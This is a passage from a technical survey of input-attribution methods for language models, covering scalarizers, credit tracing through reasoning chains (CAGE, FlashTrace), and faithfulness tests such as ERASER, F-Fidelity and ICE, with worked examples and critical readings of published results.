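"From" has the largest effect on "barking", but only because it calls for some word ending in "-ing". That effect cancels out when "barking" is contrasted with "crying" or "walking", which also end in "-ing". "Dog" explains why the model produced "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it produced "barking" rather than "walking", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

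In the translation, contrasting "noir" with "blanc" would have a similar effect on the prefix. "Le chien est" makes both colours likely, so it should receive little credit even if it is allowed to receive some. The contrast does not explain why the model wrote an adjective at all, which may be what someone wants to know about an ungrammatical sentence.

Contrasts are harder to define for whole answers. Two answers have the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ, so a clean comparison covers only that token. An analyst can instead subtract one complete answer's log-probability from the other's, but the result also reflects differences in wording and length.

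### Turning two texts into a number

All of these targets need probabilities. When a provider returns only text, the analyst has to run the model on the changed prompt, collect a new answer and measure how far it is from the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that makes this measurement a scalarizer. Their method, MExGen, can use any of several:

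| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens under the changed prompt (needs logits) |
| Sim | the cosine similarity between one vector for each whole answer |
| BERTScore | how closely the words of each answer match the most similar words in the other, using vectors that reflect context |
| BARTScore | how probable the original answer is to a separate model, BART, that has the new answer as its input |
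| Log NLI | the log-odds, according to a separate model, that the original answer implies the new one |

Log Prob is the score from re-scoring divided by the number of tokens. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the prompt's parts.

The other four depend on how a separate model measures similarity, and each can miss something. Sim may rate "The reviewer hated it" and "The reviewer loved it" as close because they share most of their words and their subject. Log NLI should detect that reversal but can miss lost detail. If the original answer is "Police found remains near a motorway" and the new one is "Police found something", the original still implies the new answer, so the score stays high. Monteiro Paes and colleagues can also test whether the new answer implies the original. Here it does not, so the test detects the lost detail.

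MExGen then has to decide which parts of a long prompt to change. It works from coarse to fine:

1. Split the prompt into sentences, and leave out fixed text such as "Context:" that nobody wants to explain.
2. Change sentences, run the model and turn each new answer into a number. Compute a score for each sentence.
3. Choose a few sentences, either by an automatic rule or by asking the user.
4. Split those into phrases along their grammatical structure until no phrase exceeds a maximum length, then merge some of the very short ones. Single words are an alternative.
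5. Score the phrases together with the remaining whole sentences.

For a prompt of 40 sentences with five phrases each, scoring every phrase by leave-one-out takes 201 runs, including one on the full prompt. If the analyst scores whole sentences first and then splits only three of them into phrases, the second round scores 37 sentences and 15 phrases, so the two rounds take 40 + 52 + 1 = 93 runs. The unsplit sentences stay in the prompt, whereas AttriBoT's hierarchical search discards them.

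The scores themselves can come from leave-one-out or from one of two cheaper relatives of LIME and the Shapley value. C-LIME fits a linear function as LIME does, but uses a fixed number of runs per part, such as ten, and changes only a few parts in each run. L-SHAP averages a part's effect over small subsets of its neighbours:

$$a_i = \sum_{B} \frac{S(x^{(B)}) - S(x^{(B \cup \{i\})})}{Z_{|B|}},$$

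where $x^{(B)}$ is the prompt with the parts in *B* replaced, *S* is the scalarizer, and $Z_{|B|}$ is the number of permitted subsets of the same size as *B*. The subsets contain only parts within a fixed distance of part *i*, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

The saving makes attribution less reliable when a document repeats itself. If the opening and closing sentences state the same fact, L-SHAP never removes both, so each can score zero. C-LIME can remove both but rarely does. A document of 40 sentences has 780 pairs, so even if each of 400 runs removed exactly two sentences, a given pair would be removed together, on average, about once every two explanations.

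In one example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the model summarised a news story about human remains. C-LIME with BERTScore attributed the summary partly to "further skeletal remains", which the model copied, and to "M54", which it replaced with "motorway". A method that only matched words would have missed "M54".

### When an answer follows a long chain of reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens long. The problem of a fixed prefix that hides the source of a claim then affects nearly the whole output. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, using Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several key facts in a long text. (Wenbo Pan is not the Pan of the bandit method.) They used AttnLRP to explain the answer tokens, and compared correct answers given directly with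 correct answers given after reasoning.

When the model generated reasoning, the share of attribution on generated tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. More importantly, the scores for the input tokens also got worse. When Pan and colleagues ranked the input tokens alone, the share of known key tokens in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%. Excluding generated tokens from the ranking, as a prompt-conditioned explanation does, was evidently not enough to identify the key input tokens reliably.

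A prompt sentence can affect the final answer through text the model has already generated. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". If the analyst deletes "Each box holds 4 pens" but keeps the first step, the probability of "7" hardly changes, because the model can still use the 12 in its own text, even though it needed the deleted sentence to calculate that 12.

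Explaining the whole response instead of the last line helps, because the deletion does make "3 × 4 = 12" less likely. But a simple sum gives every generated token the same weight. If the model writes 500 tokens on an approach it later abandons, the prompt words behind that approach will get a lot of credit for an answer they may not have influenced.

Another option is to delete the sentence, let the model reason again from the beginning, and compare the final answers with a scalarizer. This includes the sentence's indirect influence through intermediate steps. Nguyen regards it as a different question from re-scoring, because the new response may take another route. It also takes a lot of compute. Testing 40 sentences with 5,000 tokens of reasoning per run means generating about 200,000 tokens, and more if the answers vary by chance. The methods below estimate the indirect influence from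 a single response.

### Tracing every path with CAGE

The usual way to attribute a whole response, which Walker and Ewetz (2025) call row attribution in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, is to compute scores separately for each output token, discard the scores of generated tokens, and add up those of the prompt tokens. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), also combines ordinary attributions for every step of the response, but it keeps the scores of generated tokens and uses them to pass credit back to earlier tokens.

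It can start from any attribution method, at the level of tokens or sentences. For each generated part, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that every part has incoming weights adding up to 1. In the pen problem, the results might look like this (with invented scores, and leaving out the question itself):

| Part to explain | 3 boxes | 4 pens each | gives away 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
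|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12, original scores | 2 | 2 | −1 | |
| 3 × 4 = 12, weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| 12 − 5 = 7, original scores | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 12 − 5 = 7, weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the final step, row attribution gives 75% of the prompt's credit to "gives away 5". CAGE distributes the intermediate step's weight of 0.6 in proportion to that step's own weights. "3 boxes" and "4 pens each" then both get 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35, and "gives away 5" stays at 0.3.

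A longer response has many paths from a prompt word to the answer. The influence along each path is the product of its weights, and CAGE adds up all the paths. If *A* is the matrix of weights, with a row for each part to explain, the total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

*A* contains the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence through one intermediate part, and so on. The series is finite because a token can influence only later tokens. The prompt's scores for any generated part add up to 1. This holds for the first generated part because it depends only on the prompt. It holds for each later part because all its weight goes either to the prompt or to earlier generated parts, for which the prompt's scores also add up to 1.

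The matrix calculation is quick, but filling in the matrix may be slow. A gradient method needs a backward pass for every generated token. Leave-one-out needs one altered run for each part of the prompt and the response, since a single run re-scores everything after the altered part.

Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. Its scores always add up to 1, so they can't show that the prompt as a whole had little influence. Even if the model ignores most of the prompt and answers from memory, the prompt's scores still total 1. The method also drops negative scores, which removes evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz dropped them because negative values made signs flip along the graph's paths and magnitudes grow out of control. The version without negative scores was more faithful in most of their comparisons.

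Multiplying the weights also assumes that a later step depends on the whole of an earlier one. If the model had written "3 × 4 = 12, and she gives away 5" as one sentence, the conclusion might use only the 12, but CAGE would pass credit to everything that contributed to the sentence. Working with single tokens reduces this problem but requires more computation.

The same doubt applies to one of Walker and Ewetz's examples. They asked a model to list three facts from a prompt containing five, then used CAGE to explain the second and third facts it listed. CAGE gave some credit to the prompt sentence behind the first listed fact. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used. That may well be right, but CAGE would give the same credit if the later items had only copied the first one's format.

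### Tracing blocks of reasoning with FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace for responses where attributing each token separately takes too long. They say that Integrated Gradients can take over ten hours to explain a 5,000-token response.

FlashTrace doesn't use gradients or remove any text. It looks at the vectors inside the model during one run and measures how much of each comes from each earlier token. If *y* is a vector and *z* the part of it that one token contributed through attention, the measure is

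$$\mathrm{Prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. With *y* = (4, −2) and *z* = (3, 1), taking away *z* leaves (1, −3). The sum falls from 6 to 4, so the contribution counts as 2. The idea comes from earlier methods that apply this measure to one target token at a time.

The saving comes from treating a whole block of target tokens, *S*, as one. FlashTrace adds up their vectors and compares the total with everything that token *j* contributed to the block:

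$$Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to token *j*, and $v_j$ is the token's transformed value vector. Because $v_j$ doesn't depend on *i*, the software can first add up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and then do the vector arithmetic once for each *j*. For a block of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 800. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for a block of 5,000 tokens, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative Pan and colleagues tried.

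To trace influence through the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the calculation. The initial pass explains the answer and gives every earlier token a share of the credit. The next pass explains the reasoning tokens, with each one's vector weighted by the share it just received. If $w^{(k)}$ contains the input tokens' shares in pass *k*, and $\rho_k$ is the share that went to reasoning tokens, the final scores are

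$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

For the pen problem, one extra pass gives the same result as CAGE because there is only one intermediate step. The two differ when the reasoning has several steps in a row. Pan and colleagues used a single extra pass in all their experiments. If the initial pass gives 90% of the credit to reasoning tokens and the extra pass leaves 80% of that credit there, the prompt receives only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. The other 72% remains in the reasoning, so the prompt words that led to that reasoning may rank too low.

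Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. On the question-answering dataset MorehopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the slower version took 11.2. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-scored tokens step by step and computed the area under the curve of the response's probability, where lower is better. The area was 0.128 for FlashTrace and 0.116 for the slower version. FlashTrace is therefore about 10% worse on this measure, which many users would accept for that speed, although Pan and colleagues describe the results as a match.

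Adding up the vectors of a block can also hide a token's influence, because its contributions cancel in the sum if it pushes two vectors in opposite directions. FlashTrace explains internal vectors rather than a logit or a probability, so it offers no natural way to explain why the model answered "7" rather than "17". Its scores are never negative, so it cannot identify words that counted against the answer.

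Later papers differ on how much of the chain has to be traced. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends recursive tracing to multi-turn conversations between agents and users. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that following a limited number of steps loses evidence carried by many weak paths. Their method, VTRACE, explains models that reason about images. It adds up all the paths with the same formula as CAGE, except that it can give longer paths less weight and does not make each token's incoming weights add up to 1. In one example chosen to illustrate the method, the part of a picture showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st along the single strongest path and 2nd when all paths were counted.

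DeltaTrace, which gives span-level explanations, does not use paths between generated tokens. Liang and colleagues report that, in tests that hide a fact in a long text, it found more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace did, by 6 to 24 percentage points. But finding a hidden fact takes little reasoning, so tracing a long chain may not improve scores on those tests.

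## Testing attributions of a class label

A faithfulness test alters the words that an attribution method scored highly, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. Such tests are fairly simple for class labels. The possible outputs are fixed in advance, so the analyst can compare a label's probability before and after the alteration, and the model can't give the same answer in other words. A one-token label also has no earlier generated tokens to hold fixed. Interpreting a fall in the label's probability is the difficult part.

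### From single cut-offs to curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave these tests their usual form for text. Their benchmark combines seven English datasets, including film reviews and claims to check against a source. Let $r_k$ be the *k* highest-scored tokens of a text *x*, and $\hat{y}$ the label that the model predicts. Comprehensiveness compares the original prediction with the prediction on the text without those tokens. Sufficiency compares it with the prediction on those tokens alone:

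$$\mathrm{comp}_k = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r_k), \qquad \mathrm{suff}_k = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r_k).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, since the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on, and low sufficiency, since those words alone should be enough to keep the prediction.

In the review "Horrific movie, don't see it.", deleting "Horrific" lowered the probability of "Negative" by 0.35 and deleting "don't" lowered it by 0.31, so the two words have almost equal comprehensiveness. If the model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.90 given only "Horrific" and 0.50 given only "don't", sufficiency is 0.05 for "Horrific" and 0.45 for "don't", because "don't" signals a negative review only in combination with other words.

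Both measures depend on *k*. DeYoung and colleagues either set it to the average number of tokens that human annotators marked as evidence in a dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

A deletion curve uses every cut-off. The analyst removes the tokens one after another, starting with the highest score, and plots the label's probability at each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the tokens in the same order. For a text of *n* tokens, the average heights of the two curves are

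$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r_k), \qquad I = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} p(\hat{y} \mid r_k).$$

A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so *D* should be low and *I* high. Averaging comprehensiveness over all values of *k* gives $p(\hat{y} \mid x) - D$, and averaging sufficiency gives $p(\hat{y} \mid x) - I$. The curves therefore measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as the ERASER formulas do, but at more cut-offs.

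One attribution method can score better than another on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues compared plain gradients with attention weights on classifiers built from BERT or an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five.

### Unfamiliar text and F-Fidelity

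These tests alter a text far more than leave-one-out. Measuring sufficiency with the top 20% of tokens means deleting the other 80% of a review, which leaves a list of words. The model may then change its prediction because the input looks strange, even if the method picked the right words. Huang and Chan see this weakness in all four measures and prefer tests that blank only part of each embedding.

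An earlier remedy, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the high-scoring parts from the training data and trains a new model on what remains. If accuracy drops sharply, those parts were important. But the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. For example, if a method always marked commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, the new model could learn to tell the classes apart by the missing punctuation, and its accuracy would reflect the gaps rather than the remaining words. ROAR also needs a new model for every attribution method.

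Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the model only once, on texts with randomly chosen tokens removed. Because the choice is random, the gaps carry no information about the label. The fine-tuning removes at most a fraction β of each text, and the test stays within the same limit. To test an explanation consisting of the *s* highest-scored tokens, F-Fidelity removes a random selection of

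$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

of them, where α is the fraction that the analyst would like to remove. With a text of 100 tokens, an explanation of 40, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test removes 10 tokens instead of 20. The score is the resulting fall in accuracy. A second version removes low-scored tokens, and accuracy should then hold up.

To check that F-Fidelity works, Zheng and colleagues started with a reasonable explanation and replaced a growing share of it with random noise. The noisier versions are worse by construction, so a sound test should rank them in order of noise. For one set of image explanations, plain removal ranked them nearly in reverse order, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where −1 is perfect, while F-Fidelity reached −0.60. F-Fidelity had little room to improve on plain removal in text, because plain removal already ranked the versions almost perfectly for an LSTM on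 film-review sentences and yes/no questions. The noise increased in steps of 20 percentage points, which made the versions easy to rank, so these results don't show that either test can separate two competent attribution methods.

F-Fidelity can also estimate how many tokens matter. Suppose that 10 tokens in a text of 100 are equally important, a method ranks them first, and the test may remove up to 10 tokens. If the analyst assumes that 5 tokens are important, the test removes 5 important ones. If the analyst assumes 10, it removes all 10. If the analyst assumes 20, it removes a random 10 of the top 20, which include only 5 important ones on average. The fall in accuracy is therefore largest when the analyst assumes the true number of important tokens. Zheng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for inputs that fall into distinct tiers of importance, provided the ranking is correct.

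The main objection to F-Fidelity is that it tests the explanation on a fine-tuned model, which may rely on different words from the model that people use, particularly if fine-tuning made it less dependent on the words it had relied on most. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained on masked text, avoids this problem because it can be tested without fine-tuning, but training on masked text isn't an option when somebody else has already trained the model.

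### Removal tests and removal methods

A deletion test measures almost the same thing as leave-one-out. If the test removes a single token, no other method can get a higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out with the same perturbation operator and target score, because leave-one-out has already found the token whose removal lowers the probability most. This is reasonable if the user wants to know what deleting a word does, but the method and the test share their errors. In the prompt about Dave in Palm Coast, most of the effect of deleting "Palm" came from the odd place name that remained. Leave-one-out would score "Palm" highly for that reason, and a deletion test would confirm the score.

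Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) report in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that Zaman and Belinkov (2022) found comprehensiveness and sufficiency to be biased towards perturbation-based methods. Zaman and Belinkov attributed this bias to noise from unfamiliar inputs.

This makes ERASER's best-known comparison harder to interpret. LIME, which learns from texts with words removed, did better than plain gradients on both measures in six of the seven datasets. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.212, compared with 0.059 for gradients. LIME may have been better at identifying the important words, or it may have benefited from being tested by word removal, the same operation it learned from. The figures can't separate these two explanations.

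This resemblance does not guarantee that leave-one-out will do well. In a test by You and colleagues on full film reviews, it ranked the tokens much worse than relevance propagation did. A simple precaution is to use different operators for scoring and testing, for example deletion for scoring and replacement words for testing. A method that relied on the peculiarities of deletion should then lose its advantage.

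### Random word sets and the ICE test

Removing almost anything from a text can lower the probability of its label, so a comprehensiveness of 0.40 means little if removing the same number of random words gives 0.38.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs, and some attribution methods did worse than these. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.583 for attention and 0.487 for random scores. On FEVER, gradients did slightly worse than random scores, with a sufficiency of 0.136 against 0.122. They did not test whether such differences could be due to chance.

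Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, build the whole test around random sets. They keep the top 20% of tokens, alter the rest and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{altered text}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{original text}) - s(\text{empty text})},$$

where *s* is the model's score for the label and NSR stands for normalised score retention. A value of 1 means that the kept words preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text. The test then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. The share of these sets with a lower NSR is the win rate, and an explanation made of random words would win about 50% of the time.

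ICE uses two operators. The first deletes the remaining tokens. The second, called retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, leaving out words on a list of label indicators. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the difference with the review phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", for which attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 on the original and 0.50 on an empty text:

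| Operator | Text the model receives | Score | NSR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | gorgeous seductive | 0.72 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Replacement | gorgeous a seductive an | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68% |

The same two words beat 46 of 50 random sets under deletion but only 34 under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty call the first result faithful and the second weakly faithful. But their thresholds count anything above 60% as faithful, so the second result, at 68%, should also be called faithful.

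Neither result is strong evidence for a single text. They calculate a p-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that did at least as well}}{50 + 1},$$

which gives 5/51, or about 0.10, for deletion and 17/51, or 0.33, for replacement. The phrase also has only ten possible pairs of words, so most of the 50 random sets would be repeats. Longer texts and averages over many texts are more informative.

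Retrieval infill does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. It keeps the text at its normal length, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". The replacements can also add evidence for a label. For example, the list of excluded words did not cover topic words in the news dataset, although an audit of 490 altered texts found possible label words in only 3.7%.

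### What ICE found

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. They used 500 texts from each of four English datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news stories to sort by topic (AG News). For each model and dataset, they tested both gradients and attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, giving 56 configurations for each operator.

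Under deletion, 18 of the 56 configurations had a win rate below 50%, meaning that the words the method chose preserved the prediction less well than random words. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients (half of all gradient configurations), and the other four used attention. In several sentences that Llama 3.1 classified, gradients gave the highest score to an opening "a" and ignored words such as "gorgeous". The win rate for these examples was zero with both operators.

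The count of 18 somewhat overstates the problem. Nine of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty give for other configurations extend up to 5.5 points on either side, so some of these nine may be no worse than random. Some of the other win rates are clearly worse than random, such as the 29.5% for gradients with GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

Gradients also produced the best result of all, which makes it hard to dismiss them:

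| Model and dataset | Scores | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | gradient | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | attention | 60.6% | 52.4% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention is slightly ahead of gradients under deletion but far behind them under replacement. Attention's win rate falls from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under replacement, the largest gap between operators in the study. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Changing the operator moved attention across that threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons.

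The 44-point gap is unusual. The gap is about three points or less in half of the 28 attention comparisons, and more than ten in only four. Three of the five changed verdicts involve gaps of six to eight points close to the threshold. The choice of operator therefore makes little difference in most cases, but the few where it matters a great deal can't be identified without running both operators.

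Text length seems to affect whether deletion or replacement gives the higher win rate. Deletion usually did on the short review sentences, while replacement did for most models on full reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80% of a long review damages the input badly, whereas replacement keeps its length.

Other choices changed the results as much as the operator did. Across five prompt wordings for SST-2, the win rate of attention in GPT-2 ranged from 43% to 73%. On German reviews, it rose from 47% when the test kept the top 10% of tokens to 67% when the test kept the top half. Replacing tokens with placeholders instead of deleting them lowered attention's win rate in GPT-2 on SST-2 from 60% to 13%. Basu and Chakraborty blame the degenerate outputs that placeholders produce in models of this type. Their formula also counts ties as losses, so the win rate drops if the model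 gives the same output whichever words remain, even if the scores are good.

Some of the models were also poor at the tasks. In the prompt experiments, GPT-2 was right on 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI pairs, about the same as guessing among three labels. An explanation can faithfully reflect a bad prediction, but a removal test can detect little when the model barely uses the text. In 2019, DeYoung and colleagues likewise found only small differences between real and random rankings for the weakest classifiers.

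In ICE, attention was better than random in 24 of 28 deletion configurations and gradients in only 14, although *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the common view that gradients are more faithful than attention. Attention's advantage may come partly from the type of test. ICE keeps the top-scored words, so it measures sufficiency, on which attention had already tended to do better in ERASER. A comprehensiveness test on the same models might favour gradients.

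Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates, but for steps in a model's written reasoning rather than input words. In 49 of the 53 cases where the two verdicts disagreed, the raw score looked good and the win rate did not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. The raw verdict depends on a threshold of 0.5 that Basu and Chakraborty chose, and results for reasoning steps may not carry over to words. Still, most random sets can match that score of 0.95, which is a good reason to report both measures.

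Using random sets makes the test take about 50 times as much computation as a single measurement. This is practical for models of this size, since the test takes roughly 15 minutes per model and dataset on one graphics card.

### Comparing the two families on labels

ICE did not test perturbation-based attribution methods on any of its seven language models, so it cannot show whether they work better than gradients on those models. Its gradient results cover only plain gradients, because Integrated Gradients needed too much memory for the larger models.

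Other evidence is thin and inconsistent. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached conflicting conclusions about which method is most faithful. *PLEX* (2025) cites an earlier study of misogyny detection in which SHAP and a sampling version of occlusion were more faithful than gradients, but Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà cite two studies in which gradient-based methods outperformed other kinds on several faithfulness measures.

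Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) ran a more recent test on labels in *DMDINTEL*, but it doesn't settle the matter. They compared their own method, DMDIntel, with Integrated Gradients and principal component analysis (PCA). DMDIntel looks for patterns in how a model's internal vectors change from one token to the next, while PCA is a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in a set of vectors. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify text, replaced the highest-scored tokens with spaces and measured the fall in accuracy.

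DMDIntel came last in four of nine combinations of model and class, although Joshi and colleagues state that it consistently came first or second. On hateful posts with Qwen3-4B, for example, accuracy fell by 57% for Integrated Gradients, 48% for PCA and 44% for DMDIntel. Across the nine combinations, PCA caused the largest fall in accuracy four times, Integrated Gradients three times and DMDIntel twice. The masking test had no random baseline and no perturbation-based competitor. The method called "SHAP" elsewhere in the paper is GradientSHAP, which estimates its scores from gradients.

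The most direct comparison of the two families is in an appendix to *ICE*, where Basu and Chakraborty tested LIME alongside other methods on BERT. The scores measure sufficiency on a scale where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | e-SNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.450 | 0.182 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.492 | 0.406 | 0.149 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.383 | 0.519 |
| Attention | 0.398 | 0.352 | 0.385 |

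LIME led on the two datasets of short texts and did badly on full reviews, where plain gradients led. LIME may have done worse on long reviews because they have many more words to score, so a fixed number of altered texts provides less information about each word. That can't be the whole explanation, since Integrated Gradients uses no random samples and did even worse on IMDB.

Integrated Gradients ranked directly after LIME on all three datasets, although it is a gradient-based method. Its scores were slightly closer to those of plain gradients on the short texts, but both it and LIME fell far behind plain gradients on full reviews. Based on the small functions compared earlier, a possible reason is that LIME and Integrated Gradients both use inputs other than the original text.

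The lead on short texts is less certain than it looks in the table. LIME was significantly better than random sets on only 11% of the SST-2 sentences, and no method was significantly better on any e-SNLI pair. Gradients were significantly better on 57% of the IMDB reviews. BERT is much smaller than current language models and reads the whole text at once, so the ranking may differ for a model that predicts the next token.

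## Testing attributions of generated text

Tests on generated text follow the same steps as tests on labels, but a change in the output is harder to interpret because a model can word the same answer in many ways, makes many predictions to write it, and may be able to produce it without the context.

Most of the predictions in an answer hardly depend on the prompt's content. Suppose a model answers "The meeting is on Thursday", and deleting the relevant sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "Thursday" from 0.9 to 0.3 but doesn't change the probabilities of the other four words. The log-probability of "Thursday" falls by 1.10, but the average fall over the whole answer is only 0.22 per word. If the answer had 200 words and only "Thursday" were affected, the average fall would be about 0.005, although the deleted sentence would matter just as much.

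Knowledge from training can make a test uninformative. If a user asks who wrote *Hamlet* and supplies an encyclopedia article, the model may give "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.97 with the article and 0.95 without it. Removing the article's best sentences will then usually change very little, so good and bad rankings look alike. An analyst can first remove the whole context and exclude questions where that makes no difference. Another option is to divide each drop in probability by the drop from removing the whole context, but in this example a drop of only 0.01 would then count as 50% of the total drop.

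### Re-scoring the original answer or generating a new one

After altering the prompt, the analyst can either re-score the original answer or let the model write a new one and compare the two meanings. Suppose that the original answer is "The reviewer hated it." An invented example shows how the results can differ:

| Removed text | Fall in log-probability of the original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
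| The acting is dreadful. | 0.6 | The reviewer hated it. |
| Answer in one short sentence. | 4.0 | The reviewer had a strongly negative opinion of the film. |
| I walked out halfway. | 3.0 | The reviewer had mixed feelings. |

Without the instruction about length, the model would word its answer differently, so re-scoring gives that instruction the largest effect. Comparing meanings gives it almost no effect, and only "I walked out halfway" matters. Re-scoring shows which parts of the prompt made this exact text likely, while generating a new answer shows which parts the model needed to give an answer with this meaning. A good attribution for one of these purposes can therefore score poorly on a test designed for the other.

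Re-scoring can detect effects too small to change the new answer, such as the 0.6 for the dreadful acting. It also involves no randomness, whereas new answers vary by chance if the model samples its words. The analyst then needs to know how much two answers to the unaltered prompt differ. Always choosing the most probable word avoids the randomness, but a tiny change in probability can then change an early word and, with it, the rest of the answer.

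Re-scoring requires probabilities, but some models return only text. For these models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to assess whether sentences of a prompt and a response belong together. The network can score new responses without running the original model. But it learns from patterns across many responses, which Rezaee and colleagues describe as observational rather than causal, so its scores may not match either test.

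Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared attributions based on re-scoring with attributions based on the similarity of new answers, using DistilBart, a small summariser, on news stories from the XSUM dataset. They tested each attribution by the fall in log-probability, by BERTScore and by BARTScore. In two of the three tests, attributions that used the same measure as the test generally did best. Attributions from re-scoring did well in all three, so the researchers recommend re-scoring when probabilities are available. Without probabilities, BERTScore came closest to the re-scoring results.

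### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, introduced two measures that use the sizes of the scores and not only their order. Zhao and Shan later adapted them to generated text to test ReAGent. Soft-NS is short for normalised soft sufficiency and Soft-NC for normalised soft comprehensiveness. As Huang and Chan set them out, the calculation has five steps:

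1. Rescale the attribution scores so that each score $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1.
2. For sufficiency, keep each token with probability $s_i$ and replace the embeddings of the others with zeros.
3. Run the model and compare its next-token probabilities $p'_v$ with the original ones $p_v$, using the Hellinger distance over the whole vocabulary:
$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2}.$$
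4. For comprehensiveness, do the reverse: remove each token with probability $s_i$, and measure the distance again.
5. Divide by $H_0$, the distance that results when every embedding is zero:
$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

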